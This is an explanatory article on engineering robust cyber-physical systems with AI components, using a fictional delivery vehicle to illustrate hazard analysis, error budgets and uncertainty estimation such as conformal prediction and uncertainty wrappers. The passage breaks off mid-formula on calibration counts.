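# Designing robust cyber-physical systems with AI components: passing uncertainty between components and degrading gracefully

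## What robustness means for a physical system that contains AI

A cyber-physical system is one in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as a vehicle, a robot or a power plant. Under the definition in *cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, the computational and physical parts together determine how the system behaves. A car running the same braking program therefore behaves differently on ice than on dry asphalt. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, divides such a system into five layers: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. Information runs through these layers in a loop, because what the actuators do changes what the sensors measure next.

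Many cyber-physical systems now contain AI components, parts whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules. Engineers use them for jobs that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as detecting people in a camera image. AI components are sometimes wrong, and their developers cannot list the wrong cases in advance. The design problem is to keep a wrong or uncertain output from causing an accident. Engineers in aviation, satellite navigation and process control faced versions of this problem long before cars used neural networks, and much of today's practice borrows from theirs.

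The example throughout is a fictional driverless delivery vehicle with invented figures. It drives through a town at 36 kilometres an hour, or 10 metres a second, and must not hit a pedestrian. A camera takes ten pictures a second. A detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, marks the people in each picture and estimates their distance. A tracker links the marks from one picture to the next and works out each person's position and speed. A motion predictor, also an AI component, estimates where each person will be a few seconds later, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and the brakes carry out the plan. Suppose half a second passes between taking a picture and braking, and the brakes then slow the vehicle by 5 metres a second every second. The vehicle covers 5 metres before it starts to slow and 10 more before it stops, so the detector must find a person in the vehicle's path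 from at least 15 metres away.

### Robustness and the properties next to it

A system is robust if disturbances, faults and unforeseen inputs change its behaviour only within acceptable limits. *Design for Robustness* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, defines robustness in terms of an acceptable level of service and an abnormal condition. A usable requirement specifies both. For example, one requirement in the slides is that the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian even if the detection model fails to recognise one. Another, that the vehicle must operate even in severe weather, cannot be tested as written because it does not define "operate" or specify how severe the weather may get. The pedestrian requirement applies to the vehicle, not the detector, so a vehicle can be robust even if its detector makes mistakes.

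Several related terms overlap with robustness. The meanings below follow the slides and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference for the vocabulary of dependable systems.

| Property | Meaning | Question for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Correct service continues over time | How many hours does it drive between failures? |
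| Fault tolerance | Service survives faults in the system's own parts | Does it still brake when one of two brake circuits leaks? |
| Resilience | The system recovers from an unexpected failure | How soon does it deliver again after its software crashes? |
| Security | Nobody without authority can read, alter or block the system | Can a stranger send it false braking commands? |
| Safety | No catastrophic consequences for people or surroundings | Does it hit anyone? |

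Avižienis and colleagues reserve "robustness" for faults that come from outside the system, whereas CMU also counts internal ones. The wider definition suits AI components better, because it is often unclear whether a failure came from an unusual scene outside the system or from sparse training data inside it. Bulusu (2025) also uses "resilience" broadly. In *SoK*, a review of fault tolerance in cyber-physical systems, a resilient system must withstand deliberate attackers and show its operators why it failed.

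The properties also conflict. For example, a vehicle that is always kept in the depot is safe but makes no deliveries. The usual way to handle this conflict is graceful degradation, in which the system moves in planned steps to a lower but still safe level of service. If it cannot continue at all, it ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked off the road.

### Small disturbances, small deviations

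Control engineers, who design the feedback loops that hold a drone level or a car in its lane, have the most exact account of "acceptable limits". Rungger and Tabuada (2013), in *A Notion of Robustness for Cyber-Physical Systems*, carry it over to systems that mix physics and software. They ask that a bounded disturbance have a bounded effect, and that the effect of a one-off disturbance fade. Their condition compares the deviation O at time t with every disturbance I up to that time:

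O(t) ≤ max over t′ ≤ t of [ μ( γ(I(t′)), t − t′ ) ] + ρ

Here γ converts the size of a disturbance into the largest deviation it can cause, μ shrinks that deviation over time, and ρ is a constant allowance. For the vehicle's position in its lane, suppose γ doubles the disturbance, μ halves the effect every second, and ρ is zero. A gust that counts as a disturbance of 0.1 metres can then push the vehicle at most 0.2 metres off its line, and after two calm seconds at most 0.05 metres of that deviation remains. If gusts of the same strength keep coming, the deviation still stays within 0.2 metres.

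A yes/no notion of correctness records whether a design satisfies its specification, but not how badly the design fails when the world departs from the model. Imagine two planners that both provably keep one metre from every pedestrian on a dry road. On a damp road, one passes a pedestrian at 95 centimetres and the other runs the pedestrian over. Both have violated the specification, so the yes/no notion classes them both as incorrect. Something similar happens in real design methods. *A theory of robust software synthesis* (2011) shows that a strategy from the classical automatic constructions may carry only trivial guarantees, so that a bounded disturbance can force the system into any state.

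The control-theory version also has a limit that matters for AI. Rungger and Tabuada's condition draws partly on input-to-state stability. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* that this notion requires a bounded disturbance and gives guarantees only with respect to that worst-case bound. They extend it to unbounded random disturbances, but the guarantees then hold only in probability. Both versions are hard to apply to a pedestrian detector, because a slight change in the light can flip its output from "person" to "no person", and it is not obvious how to measure the distance between those two answers.

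Machine-learning researchers measure robustness differently, by how much a model's performance drops when its input gets worse. Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, tested models that forecast sensor readings in settings such as water treatment and electricity supply. They divide a model's error on clean data by its error on disturbed data, average that ratio over rising severities, and multiply the results across types of disturbance such as noise, drift and missing data. A model that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three types of disturbance gets 0.08 overall, whereas averaging would give 0.63. The score measures only the drop in performance, so a model that is equally bad on clean and disturbed data scores close to 1.

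Schloss Dagstuhl's *Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) documents a week-long seminar in Germany in September 2016 that brought together researchers from these fields. It reports that mechanical engineers think of robustness against manufacturing tolerances, control engineers against variation in their models' parameters, computer architects against faults, security engineers against attacks, and programmers against unexpected inputs. The organisers called the result "fragmentary coverage". They wanted designs that keep their guarantees in a well-defined neighbourhood of normal operation and degrade gracefully when the assumptions are false. One discussion group found that discrete systems still lacked suitable measures of distance, which is the same problem the detector has. Another group judged that robust performance from machine learning was increasingly important and hard to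 guarantee.

Gaps between disciplines also cause accidents. Bulusu describes a controller that is provably stable at its assumed sampling rate, until an overrunning operating-system task delays it beyond the limit assumed in the proof. The control engineer assumed the delay was bounded, the software engineer did not know the proof depended on that bound, and neither made a mistake by their own field's standards.

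### From fault to failure

Engineers use three linked terms from Avižienis and colleagues to find where trouble starts and where to stop it. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. One component's failure is then a fault for the component that depends on it, so the chain can repeat.

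Suppose the detector's training images contained very few people under umbrellas. That gap is a fault, which stays dormant on sunny days. On a wet evening, a woman with an umbrella steps off the kerb 18 metres ahead. The detector computes too low a score for her, which is an error, and leaves her off its list, which is a failure of the detector. Because the list is incomplete, the tracker does not follow her, the predictor does not forecast her path, and the planner holds the vehicle's speed. The vehicle covers a metre between pictures, so the detector processes three more before she is 15 metres away and stopping in time becomes impossible. If it finds her in any of them and the rest of the chain responds at once, the error does not cause a failure of the vehicle.

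Avižienis and colleagues also separate signalled failures from unsignalled ones. A camera that stops sending pictures causes a signalled failure if the software notices. The woman's absence from the list is an unsignalled failure, since an incomplete list looks just like a complete one. A runtime monitor, a component that checks inputs, outputs or actions during operation, can turn some unsignalled failures into signalled ones. The monitor can also fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real failure. Duplicate parts help only if they fail separately, and low sun can blind two cameras at once. A single event that leads to several failures is called a common cause.

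Authors define fault, error and failure differently. Bulusu defines a fault as any deviation in a signal, an error as a deviation in the estimated state, and a failure as a breach of a safety or mission condition. Under these definitions, the incomplete list is the fault and the training data lie outside the chain from fault to failure. An assessor who compares two safety analyses should therefore check which definitions each one uses.

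### Wrong while working as built

Classical safety engineering assumes that a part either meets its specification or is broken. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguishes component failures that happen over time from implementation errors in hardware and software. Engineers describe failures over time with a probability distribution of the time to failure. Implementation errors have no such statistics, and engineers try to prevent them through disciplined development. A trained detector's mistakes fit neither category well. They are present from the first day, like implementation errors, but they occur at a rate, like failures over time, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

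The required behaviour of an AI component is hard to specify completely. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) notes that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. The delivery vehicle's stopping distance answers much of the last two questions, but nothing comparable defines a pedestrian. Engineers turned to training data because nobody can write down the right output for every possible image. In *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, Kläs (2018) likewise concludes that developers can specify the behaviour of such components only in part and cannot assure it in all cases.

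Burton instead proposes a contract under which every input that meets certain assumptions must produce an output that meets certain guarantees. The assumptions include the operating domain, meaning the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic for which engineers designed and tested the system. Since nobody can check every input, the contract is weakened to require only that outputs meet the guarantees with at least an agreed probability. That probability is the share of inputs meeting the assumptions for which the guarantees hold, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

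Those weights are the weak point, as Burton acknowledges, because nobody knows them exactly. Suppose the detector misses 30 per cent of people under umbrellas and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If one pedestrian in 10,000 carries an umbrella, it misses about 1 person in 1,000. In a rainy town where one in 50 does, the same detector misses about 7 in 1,000.

Road-vehicle standards have adapted in stages. As Burton explains, functional safety standards such as ISO 26262 deal with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with insufficiencies, where the system works as built but certain inputs expose a weakness. ISO 21448 calls these inputs triggering conditions, and the umbrella is one. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, whereas the newer ISO/PAS 8800 addresses their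 shortcomings directly. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a complement to the other two. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers derive safety requirements partly from insufficiencies discovered during operation, so they can add requirements after the vehicle is on the road.

### Noise, ignorance and honest numbers

Engineers who cannot rule out errors can still estimate how likely they are. An uncertainty estimate accompanies an output and gives the chance that the output is wrong, or the likely size of the error. There are two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the world and its sensors. If a pedestrian stands still exactly 20 metres away and successive distance readings are 19.6, 20.3 and 20.1 metres, that scatter is aleatoric, and more training images would not remove it.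 Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If a training set held only twelve pictures of wheelchair users, two detectors trained on it might give the same wheelchair user scores of 0.9 and 0.3. A few thousand more such pictures would probably bring the scores closer together.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different remedies. The planner can allow for noise of known size by keeping a margin, such as an extra metre. When the uncertainty comes from ignorance, nobody knows how large the margin should be, so it is better to collect data or keep the vehicle out of the situation. Khan and colleagues note that variable weather or traffic counts as aleatoric, but as epistemic when developers have modelled or tested it inadequately, so the same rain can be both.

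An uncertainty estimate can itself be wrong, and a single case cannot show it. A detection with a stated 2 per cent chance of error is either right or wrong, and either outcome fits the statement. Kläs makes this point and concludes that one can judge such estimates only over many cases. Calibration is agreement between stated and observed error rates. If the detector attaches a 2 per cent chance of error to each of 1,000 detections and 20 prove wrong, it is calibrated on them; with 80 wrong it is badly overconfident. Coverage is the corresponding check for ranges. If the vehicle reports 200 distances, each as an interval that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, about 190 of the intervals should do so. (In fault-tolerant computing "coverage" has an older meaning, the probability that a protective mechanism works when an error or fault occurs.)

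An average error rate can hide conditions in which a detector does much worse. Suppose 900 of those 1,000 detections came in daylight, with 2 errors, and 100 came at dusk, with 18. The overall error rate is 2 per cent, as stated, but the rate at dusk is 18 per cent. A pedestrian the detector misses has no score, so even perfect calibration of the listed detections would not have helped the woman with the umbrella. The principle for the whole design is to assume that components will be wrong, pass their uncertainty to whatever depends on them, and plan how the system will respond.

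## Deciding what the system must withstand

Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector finds 99.9 per cent of pedestrians. To judge whether that is good enough, you also need to know how many pedestrians the vehicle meets and what else could stop it after a miss. Safety engineers therefore start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to what each component must do. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts hazard analysis first and safety requirements fourth, after risk assessment and the choice of mitigations. It treats a component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the remaining error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

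The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US defence department, gives similar advice. In *AI Engineering*, Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya (2019) tell teams to design AI systems for the uncertainty inherent in their components, data, models and output. They add that some uses cannot tolerate that uncertainty, and that teams should first check whether a simpler solution than AI exists. Their short guide does not explain how to work out how much uncertainty a design must withstand, which is the purpose of hazard analysis.

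*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as an injury, and a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For the delivery vehicle, one hazard is being closer to a person in its path than its stopping distance. "The detector misses a person" is only a possible cause of that hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who write causes into their hazards tend to overlook other causes. A second hazard is braking too sharply for the traffic behind to stop in time. If analysts listed only the first hazard, a vehicle that braked sharply at every shadow would seem safe to them.

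### A fault tree from the top down

A fault tree begins with an unwanted event and breaks it down into the events that could produce it. Under an AND gate all the lower events must happen, and under an OR gate any one is enough. Suppose the delivery vehicle also has a radar that can trigger the brakes without the detector. Part of its tree then looks like this:

- The vehicle hits a pedestrian (OR)
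  - The pedestrian steps out less than 15 metres ahead
  - The brakes do not work (AND)
    - Brake circuit 1 fails
    - Brake circuit 2 fails
  - Nothing triggers the brakes in time (AND)
    - The detector misses the pedestrian
    - The radar misses the pedestrian

A minimal cut set is a set of bottom-level events that together are enough to cause the top event, and all of which are needed. This tree has three, and the first to worry about contains only one event, a pedestrian stepping out too close. No part has broken in that case. According to CMU's slides, a bottom-level event can be a false assumption about the world as well as a component violating its specification. Engineers can make such an event rarer or ensure that it causes the top event only if something else also goes wrong. Driving past parked cars at 5 metres a second instead of 10 makes the pedestrian event rarer, because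 it cuts the stopping distance from 15 metres to 5. The radar ensures that a miss by the detector is not enough on its own to cause the top event.

### Guide words on one signal

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industry, works from the bottom up. The team writes down what a component should do, applies a list of guide words to that description to generate deviations, and traces each deviation to its effect on the system. CMU applies "no", "less", "late" and "reverse" to an emergency braking command, and "reverse" turns it into a command to accelerate. The guide words below suit the list of people that the delivery vehicle's detector sends to the tracker.

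| Guide word | Deviation | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A person in the picture is not on the list | The planner holds its speed |
| Late | The list arrives 0.3 seconds after it should | Stopping takes 18 metres instead of 15 |
| Wrong | A person 16 metres away appears as 22 metres away | The planner has 1 metre to spare but calculates with 7 |
| Stale | The camera has frozen, and each new list repeats an old picture | After one second every distance is 10 metres too long |
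| Overconfident | A shape has a stated 1 per cent chance of being a person, but 20 per cent of such shapes are people | The planner does not slow down for it |

A late list and a stale one need different checks, because a timer catches a list that doesn't arrive but not one that arrives on time with old data. "Overconfident" applies only to outputs that carry an uncertainty estimate. A team drawing the fault tree from the top could easily stop at "the detector misses the pedestrian" without considering overconfidence.

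### The control loop

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding possible accidents, including those in which every part works as specified. Analysts draw the system as control loops. In each loop, a controller receives feedback from a process and sends it commands based on a process model, which is the controller's internal record of the process's state. In the delivery vehicle, the planner is a controller, and the tracker's output makes up much of its process model.

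Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the planner's braking command can go wrong in each:

1. It is absent when a person is in the path and within stopping distance.
2. It is present when the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind.
3. It comes too late.
4. It ends too soon, while the person is still in the path.

The analysts then look for scenarios that explain each unsafe command. In a scenario for the last command, a woman is crossing, the vehicle is braking, and steam from a drain hides her for half a second. The detector lists only visible people. The tracker drops anyone absent from three images in a row, a rule meant to remove false detections. The planner releases the brakes when no one is tracked in the path. Each component meets its specification, but the vehicle accelerates towards her. The planner lacks feedback that part of the road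 is hidden.

Leveson and Thomas describe a real loss of this type. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, their sensors falsely signalled a touchdown. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

### What each method adds

A fault tree shows which combinations of events are enough to cause an accident, and analysts can assign probabilities to those events. Guide words help find deviations in a single signal that a top-down analysis may miss. STPA also identifies unsafe interactions and missing feedback, but it doesn't assign probabilities. Because it is a worst-case method, analysts must keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists.

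Researchers disagree about how much more STPA finds than older methods. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios the older methods found and many others. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, reports the best-controlled comparison, on a fertiliser plant. A HAZOP team analysed the plant before it went into operation and produced 436 actions, but missed a valve requirement that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire then analysed the same design with less than half the people and time, and anticipated the causes. This comparison covers only one plant and is reported by STPA's inventor, who concedes that very few scientific comparisons exist. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis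 (FMEA), which starts from the ways each component can fail. They found that the two methods gave similar results on a car's collision avoidance system.

Any of these methods also depends on what the analysts assume. *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) analyses emergency braking for a driverless car and assumes that predicted paths of surrounding objects are available. If the delivery vehicle's team took "available" to mean "correct", their analysis would leave out the motion predictor's mistakes. Using several methods is a sensible precaution because the evidence is mixed. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists fault trees, FMEA and STPA among the techniques for Waymo's driverless cars, and describes STPA as useful for dangerous interactions that are not obvious.

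### An error budget

Once the team has a tree, it can divide the tolerable risk among the branches. Suppose the delivery vehicle meets 10 pedestrians an hour who would be hit if it did not brake, and the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of them. That makes 0.01 misses an hour. Suppose also that collisions that begin with a miss may happen at most once in a million hours. (Brake failures and other causes need budgets of their own.) Then:

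collisions per hour = encounters per hour × P(miss) × P(other layers fail | miss)

0.000001 = 10 × 0.001 × 0.0001

The remaining layers may therefore fail in at most 1 of every 10,000 misses. Without those layers, the detector would have to miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 10 million.

A miss here means the detector does not find the person in any picture taken before the vehicle is 15 metres away. The team has to measure the miss rate by counting whole encounters, because a person under an umbrella in one picture is still under it in the next two. If the detector overlooked a person in 1 picture out of 10, at random, it would do so three times in a row only once in 1,000. When the same umbrella causes all three failures, that figure is too low.

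The same mistake is more dangerous between layers. The last probability in the formula is the chance that the other layers fail *given that the detector has already missed the person*. Suppose the vehicle also has a radar and a thermal camera, either of which can trigger the brakes, and each overlooks 1 person in 100 in tests. If they fail independently of the detector and of each other, both fail in 1 in 10,000 of the detector's misses, which just meets the budget. Now suppose that in 5 per cent of the detector's misses a parked van hides the person from all three sensors until it is too late. The other layers then fail in slightly more than 5 per cent of misses, and the vehicle has a collision about every 2,000 hours, 500 times the permitted rate. Slowing down beside parked vans would help, but a better radar or thermal camera would make little difference.

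Layers can also fail together for reasons that are not physical. CMU's slides cite a 1986 experiment on programs written separately from one specification, and conclude that different teams make similar mistakes. Two detectors trained on the same pictures could likewise miss the same cases. The relevant test of a second layer is therefore how it handles the cases the first layer missed, but at 0.01 misses an hour, the vehicle would need a million hours to collect 10,000 of them.

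Leveson and Thomas object to assigning any failure probability to software, because software does not fail at random. Their objection is weaker for a learned detector, whose misses do occur at a rate. But that rate depends on the weather, so a failure budget worked out for a dry town does not carry over to a rainy one.

### From a system requirement to a module's uncertainty

The budget limits how often the detector may be wrong. It does not specify how good the detector's uncertainty estimates must be, and that depends on what the other components do with them. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, derive such a requirement from one on the whole system. They start with a cost C for the system's final output and require that it rarely exceed a threshold c:

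P(C > c) < α

They then treat the system as a chain of contracts like the one Burton proposes for a single component. Given the contract of the whole system and that of the downstream modules, one can work out what the upstream module must guarantee. Let z be the type of scene, and let l describe how the module's stated uncertainty relates to its actual error. The requirement becomes:

Σ P(C > c | l, z) · P(l | z) · P(z) < α, summed over all l and z

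P(z) is how common each type of scene is. P(C > c | l, z) is how often the downstream modules produce a bad result for each combination of l and z. Engineers estimate it by running those modules on recorded data and counting the bad results. Once both are known, the inequality limits P(l | z), which describes how the uncertainty estimate behaves in each type of scene.

In an invented example, the detector's calibration error l is either small or large, and at most 5 per cent of the tracker's results may be bad. One tracker gives bad results in 2 per cent of cases when the error is small and 40 per cent when it is large. To stay within the limit, the error can be large in just under 8 per cent of cases at most. With a second tracker, which gives bad results in 2 per cent of cases when the error is small and 10 per cent when it is large, the error can be large in up to 37 per cent of cases.

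Deglurkar and colleagues found this pattern in a real system that warns pilots before landing if there are vehicles on the runway. A neural network detects objects in pictures from cameras on a Boeing aircraft and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker turns the scores into a probability that the object exists. To measure calibration error for each tracked object, they grouped the detections by score and box properties, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct detections in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. They counted a result as bad if the tracker's probability was off by more than 0.4. Over 12 landing scenarios, bad results became more frequent as calibration error grew, most steeply for a "naive" tracker that used each score by itself. Two other trackers, "regression" and "histogram", used the mean and variance of recent scores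 and tolerated poor calibration better. A calibration target set for the detector without considering the tracker would therefore be too strict for some designs or too lax for others.

Their second system was driving software, tested on 12,452 samples of recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore. Here l combined the motion predictor's stated uncertainty with whether its error was below a threshold, and z recorded whether the nearest road user was within 5 metres. One planner kept further away from that road user as uncertainty rose. High uncertainty therefore improved safety, measured by distance, but worsened an overall driving cost that included progress and lane-keeping. A requirement based on distance alone would favour a predictor that always reported high uncertainty. A second planner gave more weight to staying in its lane as uncertainty rose, and in most conditions it performed best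 at moderate uncertainty.

### How much disturbance a design tolerates

Deglurkar and colleagues also measured robustness from input to output. They disturbed the input by an amount ε, calculated the average cost, and found the set of ε values that kept this cost below a threshold. The larger this set, the more robust the design. Because each trial was slow, they tested a few values, fitted a statistical curve to the results, and counted only values of ε that they were 90 per cent confident would keep the cost below the threshold.

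For the runway system, the disturbance was a change in image brightness. The table gives each design's error rates at normal brightness and the share of the tested brightness range in which it stayed below the chosen limits.

| Tracker | Miss rate | Range tolerated for misses | False positive rate | Range tolerated for false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores confidence scores | 0.217 | 93% | 0.048 | 80% |
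| Naive | 0.286 | 22% | 0.032 | 0% |
| Regression | 0.227 | 77% | 0.075 | 56% |
| Histogram | 0.204 | 82% | 0.079 | 17% |

The tracker that ignored uncertainty was the most robust on both measures. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that when brightness makes the detector drop objects, no tracker can do much to recover them. The three trackers that used the scores did tolerate more disturbance when judged on how accurately they located objects. The naive tracker's zero looks odd, since its false positive rate at normal brightness was well below the limit of 0.11. The zero probably reflects uncertainty in a curve fitted to only 11 brightness levels.

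In the driving system, the researchers altered the other road user's last recorded acceleration and turning rate. The best design for safety kept away from road users whose motion was uncertain. It tolerated 7.3 per cent of the tested range, against 3.6 per cent for a planner that ignored uncertainty. Both lane-keeping designs tolerated the whole range on overall driving cost but none of it on safety. Changing the uncertainty measure used with the avoiding planner moved its overall driving cost from better than the baseline to worse, so engineers need to choose the measure and the planner together.

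These results depend on thresholds the designer picks and on data that must represent real operation. The method also assumes an open loop, in which the system's actions do not affect its later inputs. The delivery vehicle does not meet this assumption, because braking changes the camera's later images.

### Situations that nobody listed

One objection is that the rarest situations are the ones nobody thinks of. According to CMU's slides, it is generally impossible to build a complete fault tree. The National Academies add that a system in an open world will meet new kinds of objects even inside its operating domain, and that developers cannot check before deployment whether the novelties they tested resemble those the system will encounter.

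Engineers can often list classes of effect even when they cannot list the causes. Nobody can name everything that might make a detector miss a person, but all these causes lead to the same few deviations in the list of detections that the tracker receives. Leveson and Thomas say their four types of unsafe command are provably complete. Sharma and colleagues met a small version of the problem when they tried to sort obstacles into kinds and found that a dustbin could start rolling in the wind. They settled on two classes, things that can move and things that cannot.

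This reply is correct but incomplete. The four types cover commands, but people still have to think of the contexts in which a command is unsafe, and a list of effects does not show how often each will occur. It may also leave out how quickly an effect can develop. Leveson describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Everyone believed that a liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst, so nobody had listed that reaction as a possible cause. Excess pressure was a familiar effect, and the plant had relief devices for it. They worked as designed, but the pressure rose too fast for them. For the delivery vehicle, "a person in the path who is not on the list" covers people with umbrellas, people in costumes and cases nobody has imagined, but the requirement must also state how close and how suddenly that person may appear.

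## Obtaining an uncertainty estimate that can be relied on

The delivery vehicle's detector attaches a score between 0 and 1 to each person on its list. Such scores are mostly not real probabilities, as *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) explains. They tend to be overconfident, so the chance of error at a score of 0.98 tends to be higher than 2 per cent. To get a reliable estimate, somebody has to count the detector's errors on cases it has not learned from.

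### Where a confidence score comes from

For each candidate in a picture, the network computes one number for "person", z₁, and one for "no person", z₂. The softmax function turns the two numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score for "person" = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

If z₁ is 4 and z₂ is 0, the score is 0.982. If both numbers double, the score rises to 0.9997, but z₁ is still larger. A detector whose numbers all doubled would therefore make the same decisions, and the same mistakes, with higher scores. Training tends to have this effect because the error measure it minimises keeps falling as the numbers grow, even after the network classifies almost all its training pictures correctly. The scores also have to add up to 1 even when a picture resembles nothing in the training set, so a plastic sheet blowing across the road can get a high score for either answer.

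Recalibration corrects the scores afterwards. Engineers hold back some labelled pictures, compare the detector's scores with the share of correct answers, and adjust the scores to match. One common method divides z₁ and z₂ by a constant, and a constant of 2 would undo the doubling above. This can make the scores right on average, but the correction depends only on the score. If a detection at dusk and one at noon both score 0.98, they get the same corrected score, even though the detector described earlier was wrong in 18 per cent of cases at dusk and 2 per cent overall. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as the time of day.

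### Asking the model several times

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same job, usually from different random starting points. Suppose five networks score the same shape 0.95, 0.9, 0.97, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.76, and the wide spread suggests that the training data are not enough to determine what the shape is. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, gives a similar spread from a single network if engineers leave it on in operation and run the same picture through, say, 20 times. This requires training and storing only one network, but all 20 passes must fit into the tenth of a second between pictures.

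Ensembles need a lot of computation and carry no statistical guarantee, as Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) note in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*. Disagreement among the networks is useful evidence of gaps in what they have learned, but agreement is weaker evidence that there are no gaps, because five networks trained on the same pictures have all learned from the same few examples of umbrellas.

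*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that if engineers train another network to predict the detector's errors, nothing guarantees that the predicted errors match the real ones. The engineers may therefore still lack an uncertainty estimate they can rely on. Conformal prediction and the uncertainty wrapper avoid this problem by checking the model against separate labelled data, the calibration data.

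### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single answer into a range or set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For the detector's distance estimates, it works like this:

1. Collect n calibration cases in which the true distance is known, and compute the size of the detector's error in each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a tolerable share of misses, α, and take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
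4. Put an interval of that size on both sides of every new distance.

With 999 cases and an α of 5 per cent, the position is 950. If the error there is 1.2 metres, a person whom the detector places at 20 metres gets an interval from 18.8 to 21.2 metres. The reasoning needs no knowledge of how the network works. If the new case is the same sort of case as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and so has a 95 per cent chance of being among the smallest 950. Slides from ANITI (2024), an AI institute in Toulouse, write the guarantee as

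P( Y ∈ C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

where X is the new input, Y the true value and C(X) the interval or set. When the answer is a category, the set can be {person}, {no person} or both, and a set with both answers expresses doubt.

To count as "the same sort of case", the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. For example, pictures from a dry summer are not exchangeable with a picture taken in a November fog.

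The guarantee is also an average. MAPIE, a software library for conformal prediction, controls marginal coverage, which is the coverage over all cases together, so it does not guarantee any particular coverage at dusk. The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that the team might have collected. If a team calibrates once with 99 cases, the true coverage is typically within about 2 percentage points of 95 per cent. With 999 cases, the typical deviation is 0.7 points.

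### The uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced a different method in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*: a wrapper that treats the model as an unmodified black box and estimates how likely its current output is to be wrong. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, developed the method, and its researchers also ran the wrapper studies described here. According to the institute's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates*, it has since worked with the engineering firm IAV to apply the method to an existing AI component.

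The wrapper covers three sources of doubt:

- **Model fit.** The detector makes some mistakes even on clear pictures of ordinary pedestrians.
- **Input quality.** Rain, darkness or a dirty lens makes mistakes more likely.
- **Scope.** The vehicle may be somewhere the detector was never meant to work, such as a motorway.

For the delivery vehicle, a team would build the wrapper in these steps:

1. Define the failure that the estimate refers to, such as "a person within 25 metres is missing from the list".
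2. Choose factors that affect the quality of the pictures and that the vehicle can measure, such as rain, light and dirt on the lens.
3. Run the detector on labelled pictures and record whether the failure occurred in each. An algorithm then grows a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions about the factors, and picks each question to separate failures from successes as well as possible. Every path through the tree ends in a leaf, a group of situations with similar error rates.
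4. Send fresh calibration data through the finished tree and count the cases and failures in each leaf. These data must be representative of the operating domain. Merge leaves that contain too few cases.
5. Compute an upper limit on the error rate in each leaf.
6. On the road, find the leaf for the current situation and combine its limit with the estimated chance that the vehicle is out of scope.

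The definition of failure affects when a wrapper can estimate uncertainty. A wrapper that defines failure as missing a person can attach an estimate even to an empty list, which has no scores, because rain and darkness are measurable whether or not the detector finds anyone. However, some useful factors are unavailable on the road, such as the distance to a person the detector has missed, a factor Gerber and colleagues use as an example.

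### What a calibration count proves

Three errors in 1,000 cases do not prove an error rate of 0.3 per cent, because the team may have been lucky. The wrapper therefore uses the highest error rate that is still compatible with the count. If the true rate is u, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in n independent cases is

Σ (n choose i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

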